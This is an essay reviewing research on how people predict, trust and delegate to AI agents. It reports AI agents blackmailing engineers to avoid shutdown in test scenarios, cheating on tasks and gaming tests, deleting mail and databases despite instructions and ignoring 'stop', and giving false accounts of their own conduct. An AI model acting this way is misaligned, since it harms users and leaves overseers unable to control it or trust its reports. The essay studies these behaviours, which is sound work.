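*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* measures how much people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to the next. Its 240 participants used a simulated AI that was more accurate at some tasks than at others. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, they revised their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule would require, so they were slow to correct a mistaken initial estimate.

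A carry-over of 3 to 4 points in 10 is well short of treating the AI as equally good at everything. Some of it may come from differences between people, since those who are optimistic about AI tend to be optimistic about every task. A user who knows nothing about an AI's travel advice may also reasonably treat its grammar as a small clue to the quality of that advice.

Vafa and colleagues' results also count against the idea that people see intelligence as a single ability. For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change participants' estimates for the other. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy was unlikely to affect what people expected of its arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalise between subjects when they think both depend on the same human ability, as with mathematics and physics. On this view,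 people assume that the tasks humans find hard are also hard for AI, and that skills that go together in humans also go together in AI. The two sets of findings may differ because Vafa and colleagues showed people a single answer, whereas participants in the simulation saw a series of results from which they could form a general impression.

People can accurately predict what an AI will do even if it doesn't resemble a person. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) gives the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people know exactly what to expect of it. The paper distinguishes between how well a tool's strengths match what users already expect and how certain users are about where those strengths end. When the match is good, users need fewer observations to become certain. An AI with strange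 but stable weaknesses could become as predictable as a calculator, provided its users notice the failures and attribute them to the AI.

People may not predict where an agent will succeed or fail. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 people, all familiar with conversational AI, use Microsoft's Copilot to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. When Copilot failed to give them what they wanted, participants frequently blamed themselves for writing a poor prompt. Someone who reasons like this learns little about what the system cannot do. Many also believed that the same question would get the same answer later if Copilot's sources had not changed. However, the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested often succeeded on one run and failed on the next.

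## When expecting human-like conduct works and when it fails

What people know about humans often helps them predict what a language model will do, although relying on it led them to misjudge GPT-4o's generosity and ChatGPT's mathematics. If an agent has to book a table and the restaurant is full, it will probably suggest another time or try somewhere nearby, as a human assistant would. A user who knows nothing about language models can predict this.

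### Dennett's recipe for prediction

Taking Dennett's intentional stance towards a system means working out what a rational agent with the same information and goals would do, and predicting that the system will do it. Dennett defended the method on the grounds that it works. In his view, having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way.

The alternatives to expecting human-like conduct are hard to use with language models. The physical stance would require predicting an email by following the billions of calculations that produce it, which nobody can do. The design stance helps only a little, because engineers choose how to train a model but don't write the rules it ends up following. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that nobody can fully predict an agent's behaviour from its design. They want researchers to study agents as they study other things that behave,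 by watching them and changing their surroundings.

Suppose a programmer gives an agent code that fails a test, and the agent can read the files and has the goal of making the test pass. Someone taking the intentional stance would predict that the agent will read the error message, find the faulty function, change it and run the test again. This is a good forecast that takes little effort. But the agent could also reach its goal by rewriting the test so that it always passes. A human colleague probably wouldn't do this, because she also cares about her reputation and whether the code works. So to predict an honest repair, we have to assume more about the agent than that it pursues its goal rationally.

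Cherep and colleagues recall a nineteenth-century dispute about how far such assumptions should go. The naturalist George Romanes studied animals' minds by imagining what he would do in their place. Lloyd Morgan objected that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain its behaviour. Romanes's method is easier to justify for language models than for animals, because the models learned from human writing.

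### The assistant as a character in a story

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, develop this excuse into a theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. They compare a language model to an author who can write many characters, and say that a user talks to one of those characters.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how a text continues. To predict a story, it has to keep track of what the characters know and want. Marks and colleagues gave an early version of Claude the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm reference. The researchers call the characters that a model learns to simulate "personas".

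Developers then train the model on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate answers. According to the theory, this stage mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model can already write. Marks and colleagues concede that attributing beliefs or goals to the model itself may be a mistake. But they think it is sensible to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, just as we discuss David's, because the model has to represent them to write the Assistant's lines.

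The best evidence that expecting human-like conduct can work comes from experiments where training had surprising side effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. On the persona account, someone who secretly adds security holes to a customer's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like that sort of person. Training on the same code no longer had this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. Ordinary knowledge of people correctly suggests that the two kinds of training would have different effects.

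The character need not be an ordinary human. The Assistant is an AI, and the training text contains many stories about AI. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a half-sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from discussions of AI catastrophe. In another case, a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper might write the same message, but a customer who expected the model to show up as a human would have been wrong.

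Language models also make mistakes that no competent person makes, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who thinks water boils at 50°C and so writes a scientist who thinks the same. They expect the Assistant to have human-like intentions, but the underlying model may carry them out badly.

This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test if human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and strange behaviour is dismissed as poor execution. It also doesn't help a user, who loses the same amount of money whether an agent had strange intentions or carried out good ones badly. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and whether the model might pursue goals that belong to no character. Their theory is probably more useful to developers who want to know how training will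 change a model than to someone deciding whether to give an agent her password.

### What Anthropic found about emotion concepts

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) give some reason to take seriously the idea that an AI behaves differently under pressure, though many people would call it naive. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity as it processed those stories, then subtracted the average for all emotions. This left a pattern specific to that emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

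These patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varies between prompts. Activity along the emotion vectors changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

The researchers also tested whether the patterns influence what the model prefers. They had it choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into chess-style ratings. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. The patterns also changed how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests.

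Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that is modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion and is driven by patterns inside the model. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. A user who expects an agent to cut corners when a task becomes desperate may therefore be right, even if the agent feels no desperation.

But the comparison with people fails for lasting moods. A person who has had a bad morning may still be irritable in the afternoon. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that stores the Assistant's mood. The patterns follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, which may be the user's or a story character's. The model can still behave as if a mood had continued, because it can look back at earlier text. If that text is removed, the mood presumably ends.

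### Whether good character carries over

We usually lend our house keys to people because they have been honest in other matters. This works because a person's character is fairly stable across situations, at least in our experience. If an agent also has a stable character, a user could use its polite and careful answers in chat to predict how it will behave when it can send email and delete files.

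In fictional scenarios where they controlled tools, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace most of the problem to the models' training in good conduct, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. That training was enough for chat, but the models did not apply it reliably when they could use tools.

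Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model did something harmful in three sets of scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Such examples with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 3% |
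| Examples of advising users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewriting step | 19% |

The advice result fits the persona account well. In the training examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, yet the model then behaved better when it was tempted itself. This is less certain with people, since many of us give better advice than we follow. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories about admirable AI characters cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

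Other results look less like human character. The advice training achieved almost nothing unless Claude had first rewritten its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of values more closely, and users can't know whether a company included that step. Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse in one sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, whereas calling a bookkeeper by another name would not make her dishonest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios close to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

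Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads this work at Anthropic and helped to write the persona account, so he is not hostile to the idea that Claude has a character.

The two assessments conflict less than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to very different situations, but that the most obvious kind does not. Their experiments used older models and a handful of tests, and they say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey's judgement is the better guide for someone using an agent in a new setting, because the user doesn't know which kind of training the agent had.

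Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed in the same way. OpenAI reported that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its behaviour on several unrelated tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this with one of OpenAI's downloadable models but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, or that these models had less room to improve.

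Unwanted traits can also survive attempts to remove them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied a version of Gemini that tended to get the date wrong and to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. Dropping certain examples from its training data didn't remove either habit, but having another model write the answers to those examples did. The habits had come largely from the "teacher" model that wrote the original answers, even though they didn't appear in the answers themselves.

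Since making progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic has also looked for new kinds of misconduct. In simulated workplaces, its researchers found agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Passing a well-known test of character is therefore limited evidence of how an agent will behave in a different job.

### Risky choices and small changes in wording

The participants who expected GPT-4o to gamble roughly as they did were predicting a single model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of 360 people in the United States. Each choice was between two options with different chances of winning or losing money. The researchers varied the order of the options, whether they involved gains or losses, and whether the odds were stated or had to be judged from a list of past results.

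They also compared everyone with an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. Many people would take a certain $60 over a 70% chance of $100, but this chooser takes the gamble because it is worth $70 on average.

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, work through a problem before answering, and their choices correlated with the imaginary chooser's at between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was less than 0.5. Neither group chose much like people, and even the closest of the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation with people's choices of only 0.42. Among models that anyone can download, versions with extra training in mathematical reasoning chose much more like the imaginary chooser than the ordinary versions did.

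A reasoning model can therefore be less human than a conversational one and easier to predict. A formula with four adjustable numbers predicted GPT-5.1's choices almost perfectly when the odds were stated. For people, the correlation between predicted and actual choices was 0.79, and for GPT-4.1 it was 0.55. Someone who assumed that GPT-5.1 would choose the option with the higher average payoff would have predicted its choices very well, at least for gambles this simple.

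Conversational models were sensitive to details that people mostly ignored. Swapping the order of the two options often changed their choice, as did describing the same gamble in terms of losses instead of gains. Asking for a one-sentence explanation also shifted the choices of most of these models, usually towards the higher average payoff. A user who adds "and tell me why" to a request may expect the same decision plus a reason, but may get a different decision.

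When the researchers replaced the stated odds with a list of past results, people's choices moved closer to those of the imaginary chooser, while the leading models' choices moved further away. The shift was very large for conversational models.

An earlier experiment by Cherep, Singh and Maes also found that language models were much more susceptible than people to nudges, such as a preselected option. This matters for an agent that shops online, because sellers decide which option comes first and which is highlighted.

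Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, which probably make people especially likely to pass up the higher average payoff. A wider selection might make people and models look more alike. The models also date from 2025, and today's agents usually reason before acting, so they may be less sensitive to order and wording than those conversational models. People who picture a human gambler would still mispredict them.

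### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Human expectations matter most where an agent could take a shortcut that its user would not accept. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of each model's runs that involved cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

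According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scenarios are meant to reveal cheating, so these rates may not match those in everyday work. But the differences are far too large for a user to have one expectation of how "AI" behaves. Even a user who knows one of Google's models well could be badly wrong about another.

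The report on these tests, quoted in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), treats cheating on small tasks as a warning about conduct when more is at stake. We reason the same way about a clerk who steals from the petty cash. Some evidence supports applying this reasoning to models, as InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to worse misconduct. It is less safe to infer from good conduct in one setting that a model will behave well in others, since Sonnet 4.5's clean record on blackmail did not extend to unfamiliar situations.

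A clear prohibition would stop most employees from cheating, and users might expect the same of a model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text. Some models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the files that ran the test. Kouremetis told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and in a harsher version of the instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

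The instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed by cheating under the harshest instructions, and four cheated more in response to an instruction. The type of cheating also changed, from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test. These tasks involve breaking into systems, which may encourage shortcuts, so the figures may not apply to an agent that handles invoices.

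### How an agent deleted a researcher's email

OpenClaw is a freely available agent that connects a language model to a user's accounts and takes instructions through a messaging app. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting her mail anyway.

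Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, reproduced Yue's account and described her screenshot of the messages. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and told it to stop again in capital letters at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. One, with the comment "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than 15 February except messages on a keep list. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

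Yue blamed a process called compaction. A language model can use only the text in its current input, which has a maximum length. The agent program assembles this input from the user's instructions, earlier messages and the results of previous commands. When a long task brings the input close to the limit, the program replaces older material with a summary. Yue's inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost.

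A human assistant might forget the exact wording of an instruction like this but would probably remember that there was one. An instruction missing from the summary, however, has no effect on the model. The expectation that an assistant keeps a standing instruction in mind throughout a job was therefore wrong here, although it had been right when the job was small.

The missing instruction explains why the agent didn't ask for permission, but not fully why it chose such a sweeping deletion. Most assistants would hesitate over that even if nobody had told them to wait. The summary may have described the task simply as clearing out old mail, but Yue's account doesn't show what the summary contained.

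She had sensibly tried the agent first on what she called her "toy inbox", where it worked well. If a human assistant handles a small inbox carefully, we can reasonably trust them with a larger one, because a one-line rule doesn't get much harder to remember as the inbox grows. But the toy inbox was evidently too small to trigger compaction, so the trial did not test the part of the system that failed.

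The third human assumption was that saying "stop" would interrupt the agent. A person told to stop will usually at least pause. A language model receives a message only when the program running it adds the message to the model's input, and some programs wait until the current series of commands has finished. Yue's posts do not show whether her messages were still waiting or the model received them and carried on. Either way, a request to stop depended on the same system that was causing the trouble, whereas shutting down the program or having the software enforce a confirmation step does not.

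Yue is an expert on the behaviour of AI systems, so ignorance of the technology cannot explain the incident. Her account describes a single failure and doesn't show how often agents lose instructions. But it does illustrate the limits of Dennett's stance, which he thought we must abandon when a system breaks down. Nobody could have predicted this deletion by thinking about what a conscientious assistant would want, whereas someone who knew how the program handled long inputs might have asked what would happen with a very large inbox.

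### What an agent's confession is worth

After an accident, people naturally ask the agent why it happened. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose service writes programs from plain-language requests. The agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. When he asked about this, it replied that it had panicked. It also said the data could not be restored, but he restored it.

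In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent then wrote that it had guessed when it should have checked.

The model writes such confessions afterwards, from whatever text it still has, though they sound like testimony. That text usually includes the commands it issued and an angry question from the user. The persona account suggests that the model will continue the conversation as a conscientious character would, by expressing remorse and offering a human reason. It would probably do this even if the reason were false. People also invent reasons for what they have done, but they have memories of the event that may not be in any written record.

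The explanation "I panicked" could still be partly right. Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also influenced its behaviour. Finding out whether something similar happened at Replit would require measuring the model's internal activity during the deletion, or at least repeating the situation experimentally with and without pressure, because a message written later provides neither kind of evidence.

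An agent's promise that it won't happen again is even weaker evidence. A person who makes this promise will remember the embarrassment and may change their habits. A conversation normally doesn't change the underlying model, so a new session starts without the lesson unless the agent program has saved a note and loads it. A saved note is better than a promise, but compaction can remove it, and the model may not follow it. Kouremetis's results show that models sometimes disregard instructions they have just received.

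Researchers have tested more directly how accurately models describe themselves. In 2025 a team at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One process inside the model estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, which is the method people learn at school but not the one it had used.

Models are sometimes right about themselves. Later that year Lindsey inserted patterns for particular concepts into Claude models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best models correctly named the concept about 20% of the time and hardly ever reported one when he had inserted nothing. This suggests that models have some access to their own internal states, but far too little for anyone to rely on their accounts of themselves after an accident.

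In other cases models deny or invent things about their own conduct. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, most would not admit to cheating when asked. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, according to work that Marks and colleagues cite. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers about their values depending on whether they were asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. We would not expect this from a model that was simply consulting its own beliefs.

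Because a model writes it before acting, written reasoning is usually better evidence of why the model acted than an explanation it gives later. However, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this trend continues, written reasoning will reveal less about why agents act as they do.

Some explanations separate what the model can check from what it is guessing. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare an experiment. The model inserted a clause he had not asked for, which spoiled the results. When he pressed it for a reason, it gave the date it had added the clause, said that the notes and transcript recorded no reason, and then offered a likely one. Lundqvist could check the date against his files, but he could not check the reason.

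## Whether attributing a mind makes people rely on a system more

Critics of human-like chatbots often argue that people rely too much on a system when they see a mind in it. They say that a name, a warm manner and apparent feelings encourage people to treat a chatbot as a person, so people believe its answers too readily and let it do jobs it does badly. Early research on cars and robots seems to support this claim, but most of that research measured trust, and people can say they trust a machine without doing what it recommends.

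### Iris, the self-driving car

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley compared three groups of people in a driving simulator. One group drove the car themselves, another rode in a self-driving car, and the third rode in a self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. People found Iris the most human-like and trusted it most. According to *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, physiological measurements also suggested that people were most relaxed in Iris.

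It is a little alarming that a name and a voice made people trust the car more, since neither makes it drive better. But the researchers assigned people to cars, and nobody had to choose between letting Iris drive and driving themselves. The experiment therefore shows how people felt while relying on a car, but is little evidence of whether they would choose to rely on one.

Some research on robots did look at behaviour. Natarajan and Gombolay (2020) studied people working with robots on arithmetic problems. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) reports that seeing the robot as human-like was one of the strongest predictors of both trust and compliance in that study. *Talking body* summarises two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. One covered 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants and found that human-likeness had a medium-sized positive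 effect on trust. The other covered about 11,000 people dealing with robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service, and also found a positive effect.

The usual explanation, which extends Reeves and Nass's idea, is that people who apply social rules to a machine may also expect it to have human abilities. But *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes opinion in the field as mixed. In 2019 Kulms and Kopp found that making a computer character more human-like affected people's stated trust in it more than their behaviour, which depended more on whether its advice was accurate.

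### Forty questions about countries

The 410 Americans who rated ChatGPT's mental states for Colombatto and colleagues also took a 40-question quiz. For each question, they chose which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. They then saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

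Participants' answers differed from those attributed to ChatGPT on 39% of questions, and participants switched to its answer in 58% of these cases. Those who thought ChatGPT more conscious switched slightly less often (a correlation of −0.10), the opposite of what we would expect if seeing a mind in it made people rely on it more.

| Ratings or behaviour compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's consciousness and taking its advice | −0.10 |
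| ChatGPT's consciousness and stated trust in its advice on countries | 0.11 |
| ChatGPT's consciousness and stated trust in its advice in general | 0.25 |
| Stated trust in its advice on countries and taking its advice | 0.58 |
| Stated trust in its advice in general and taking its advice | 0.41 |

A correlation of −0.10 is too small to establish that people who see ChatGPT as conscious take less of its advice. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about twice as likely if there was no link as if there was a link in either direction, which is weak evidence. But they were about 50 times as likely if there was no link as if there was a positive one. The study therefore gives strong evidence against the common claim that people who attribute a mind to a system rely on it more, at least for quiz questions.

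People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took clearly more of its advice. Those who rated its intelligence ten points higher, out of 100, switched to its answer in about three more of every hundred disagreements. People who credited it with more experience, such as fear or happiness, took somewhat less advice. Colombatto and her colleagues suggest that users may regard an emotional machine as volatile or biased, which would make it a worse source of population figures. Consciousness ratings were linked to ratings of both intelligence and experience, so the two tendencies may partly cancel out.

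The negative link with experience could also reflect differences between participants. Those who often used companion apps such as Replika thought ChatGPT more conscious and took less of its advice. They may have wanted AI more for company than for information. The researchers also note that a capacity for emotion might matter more when people want advice about a relationship.

### Saying "I trust it" and taking its advice

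In one study, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general, but they did not take more of it. Stated trust was still related to behaviour, since people who said they trusted ChatGPT's advice about the countries in the study followed it a good deal more often.

One possible reason is that "trust" covers several things. A man may trust his brother completely and still not take his word on the population of Colombia. Likewise, people who see ChatGPT as conscious may say they trust it and mean that it is honest or well-intentioned, which doesn't make its answers correct.

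Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers on any scale. This habit would strengthen the correlation between two ratings, but it wouldn't make anyone change an answer. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but under either one, a survey linking perceived consciousness to trust would be weak evidence that people who see a mind in ChatGPT follow its recommendations.

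The quiz also cannot show whether anybody relied on the advice too much, because over-reliance can only appear where following the system makes people do worse. Participants were right 62.7% of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so whenever they disagreed, either the participant or the advice was right, and each was right in about half of these cases. Someone who always switched to the advice would have scored about as well as someone who never did. The participants' final score was 63.1%, which is not a significant improvement.

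### Making the same chatbot seem more human

Colombatto and her colleagues measured beliefs that participants already held. People who think ChatGPT is intelligent may have had good answers from it, and those answers could explain both the belief and the reliance. To find out whether human-likeness itself changes behaviour, researchers have to randomly assign people to more and less human-like versions of a system.

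The second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues involved 400 people in each of six countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil). They made four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot by varying its design and its sociability. The human-like design had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and replies of varying speed and length, while the machine-like design had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral style. The sociable versions were warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's personality, while the unsociable ones kept to facts and the task. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

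People who talked to the version with both human-like features rated it 0.39 points more human-like, on a five-point scale, than people who talked to the version with neither. They also sent it more messages, with an effect size of *d* = 0.25 (the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores). But they did not rate it as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

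The participants then played a trust game with the chatbot for real money. Each had 100 points and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. Someone who sent all 100 would end up with 150 if the AI returned half of the 300 points, and with nothing if it kept them all.

People entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (*d* = 0.002). A non-significant difference can mean that a study was too small, so the researchers ran a further test, which ruled out an effect as large as *d* = 0.20. If the amounts people sent typically varied by 30 points around the average, for example, this would rule out a difference of six points or more. The human-like versions did not significantly raise stated trust across the whole sample either.

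This game was a fair test of whether warmth matters, because a player's earnings depended on the AI's generosity and not on its expertise. But participants read in the instructions that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points, so they had a good reason to ignore its warmth. The versions also differed only modestly, since GPT-4o is sociable by default. Someone who has talked to a companion app every evening for a year might behave differently.

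### Brazil and Japan

Human-like design may affect trust in some countries. In Brazil, it made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a potential friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a human-like design but an unsociable manner had the opposite effects. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues wonder whether familiarity with human-like machines makes Japanese users quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

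These differences may not be real. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect fairly large effects (*d* = 0.40) but likely to miss small ones. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three human-like versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. If human-likeness had no effect, about five of these would still pass the usual significance test by chance. The researchers describe the country results as exploratory. They report changes in how much people in Brazil and Japan said they trusted the system, but do not report matching changes in how much money people entrusted to it.

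### Competence, warmth and intelligence

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that trust stayed the same because people did not think the more human-like chatbot was any better at its job. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested warmth and competence separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. Their 58 participants, mostly students, talked to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 that were low, medium or high in each.

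On a seven-point scale, people rated the warmest chatbots 1.3 points higher for human-likeness than the coldest, while competence made no significant difference. They rated the most competent chatbots 2.3 points higher for trust than the least competent, but the warmest only 0.6 points higher than the coldest. People can therefore trust a chatbot more without seeing it as more human. However, these were only ratings, and nobody had to act on the chatbot's answers.

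The companion video that Chen and colleagues tested raised viewers' ratings of cognitive capacities but did not make them noticeably more likely to follow advice from the fictitious system Theta. Viewers may have decided how far to trust each answer by reading it, or their beliefs may have changed too little to affect their reliance. Either way, the strong link between attributed intelligence and advice-taking in the quiz may be due in large part to people's past experience with ChatGPT.

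People behaved differently when Dreyfuss and Raux presented an AI as "Morgan" instead of a black box, perhaps because the human name and logo changed what people expected it to be good at. Alex's emojis apparently had no such effect.

### A voice and the word "I"

Designers can also make a system seem human by giving it a voice or having it refer to itself as "I". *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested both with 2,165 US adults. Participants clicked to ask 20 prepared questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. They believed an AI system was answering, but the answers were scripted. Everyone got the same answers except for the opening words, which were either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half the participants also heard a computer-generated female voice read the answers aloud.

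The voice made the system seem slightly more human, by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25. It also made people rate the answers as more accurate. But it did not change how trustworthy they found the system overall, or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. That last question was the study's closest measure of reliance, though it recorded only what people intended to do.

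The word "I" had no effect on how human the system seemed, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and her colleagues suggest that "I" may make the system sound like an expert on medication but like someone with a personal opinion on careers. They also suspect that people stopped noticing a phrase that opened all 20 answers. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites this experiment among its evidence that "I" and emotional language raise credibility and lower perceived risk, which is a broader claim than the results support.

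As in the research on ChatGPT, people who found the system more human-like rated it as more trustworthy. Adding a voice made the system seem more human but did not change its overall trustworthiness rating. Some people probably view AI more favourably in every respect, so the correlation doesn't show that seeing a system as human-like makes people trust it. It is also hard to call the higher accuracy ratings a mistake, because the researchers had made sure all the answers were accurate.

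*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses data from 1,485 of the same participants, divided into four generations, so it cannot independently confirm the effect of the voice. Generation Z, then aged 18 to 26, rated the system the least human-like, about one point below average on the 25-point scale. They also rated it less trustworthy and its answers less accurate. This fits the common claim, but the ratings from Baby Boomers, then aged 58 to 77, do not, because they found the system more human-like than average and its answers less accurate.

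The voice affected all four generations in much the same way. Age made more difference to which answers people said they would check. Older participants were more likely to say they would check answers about health and medication, and less likely to say so for cooking, travel and careers. This is sensible for people who take more medicines, and it has little to do with whether the system seems like a person. The data date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how a generation that has since grown used to chatbots sees them.

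### What would have to be measured for agents

It is unclear how far these results apply to serious decisions, because a wrong answer in a population quiz has no consequences and a few minutes of talk about food gives people little reason to depend on a chatbot. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* simulated high stakes by having people identify threats and decide whether to kill, with advice from a robot. The robot influenced them about equally whether it was physically present or on a screen, and it had more influence on those who thought it intelligent. That agrees with the quiz, but the robot was talkative and expressive in both forms, so the experiment did not test a plainly mechanical one.

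Taking advice also differs from delegating a whole task (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Participants in the quiz saw each recommendation before making the final choice, but an agent's user has to decide whether to delegate without knowing exactly what the agent will do, so the decision depends much more on predicting its behaviour. Human-likeness could matter more for delegation than for advice, because someone who pictures a conscientious assistant may not think to ask for a preview. No participants in the experiments on Alex, Theta or the population quiz had to decide whether to delegate a task in this way.

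Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied people who did let an agent act. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, to do five tasks with invented documents. The tasks included finding a payment deadline, planning two days of work, checking an assignment before submission, and writing and sending an email to a professor.

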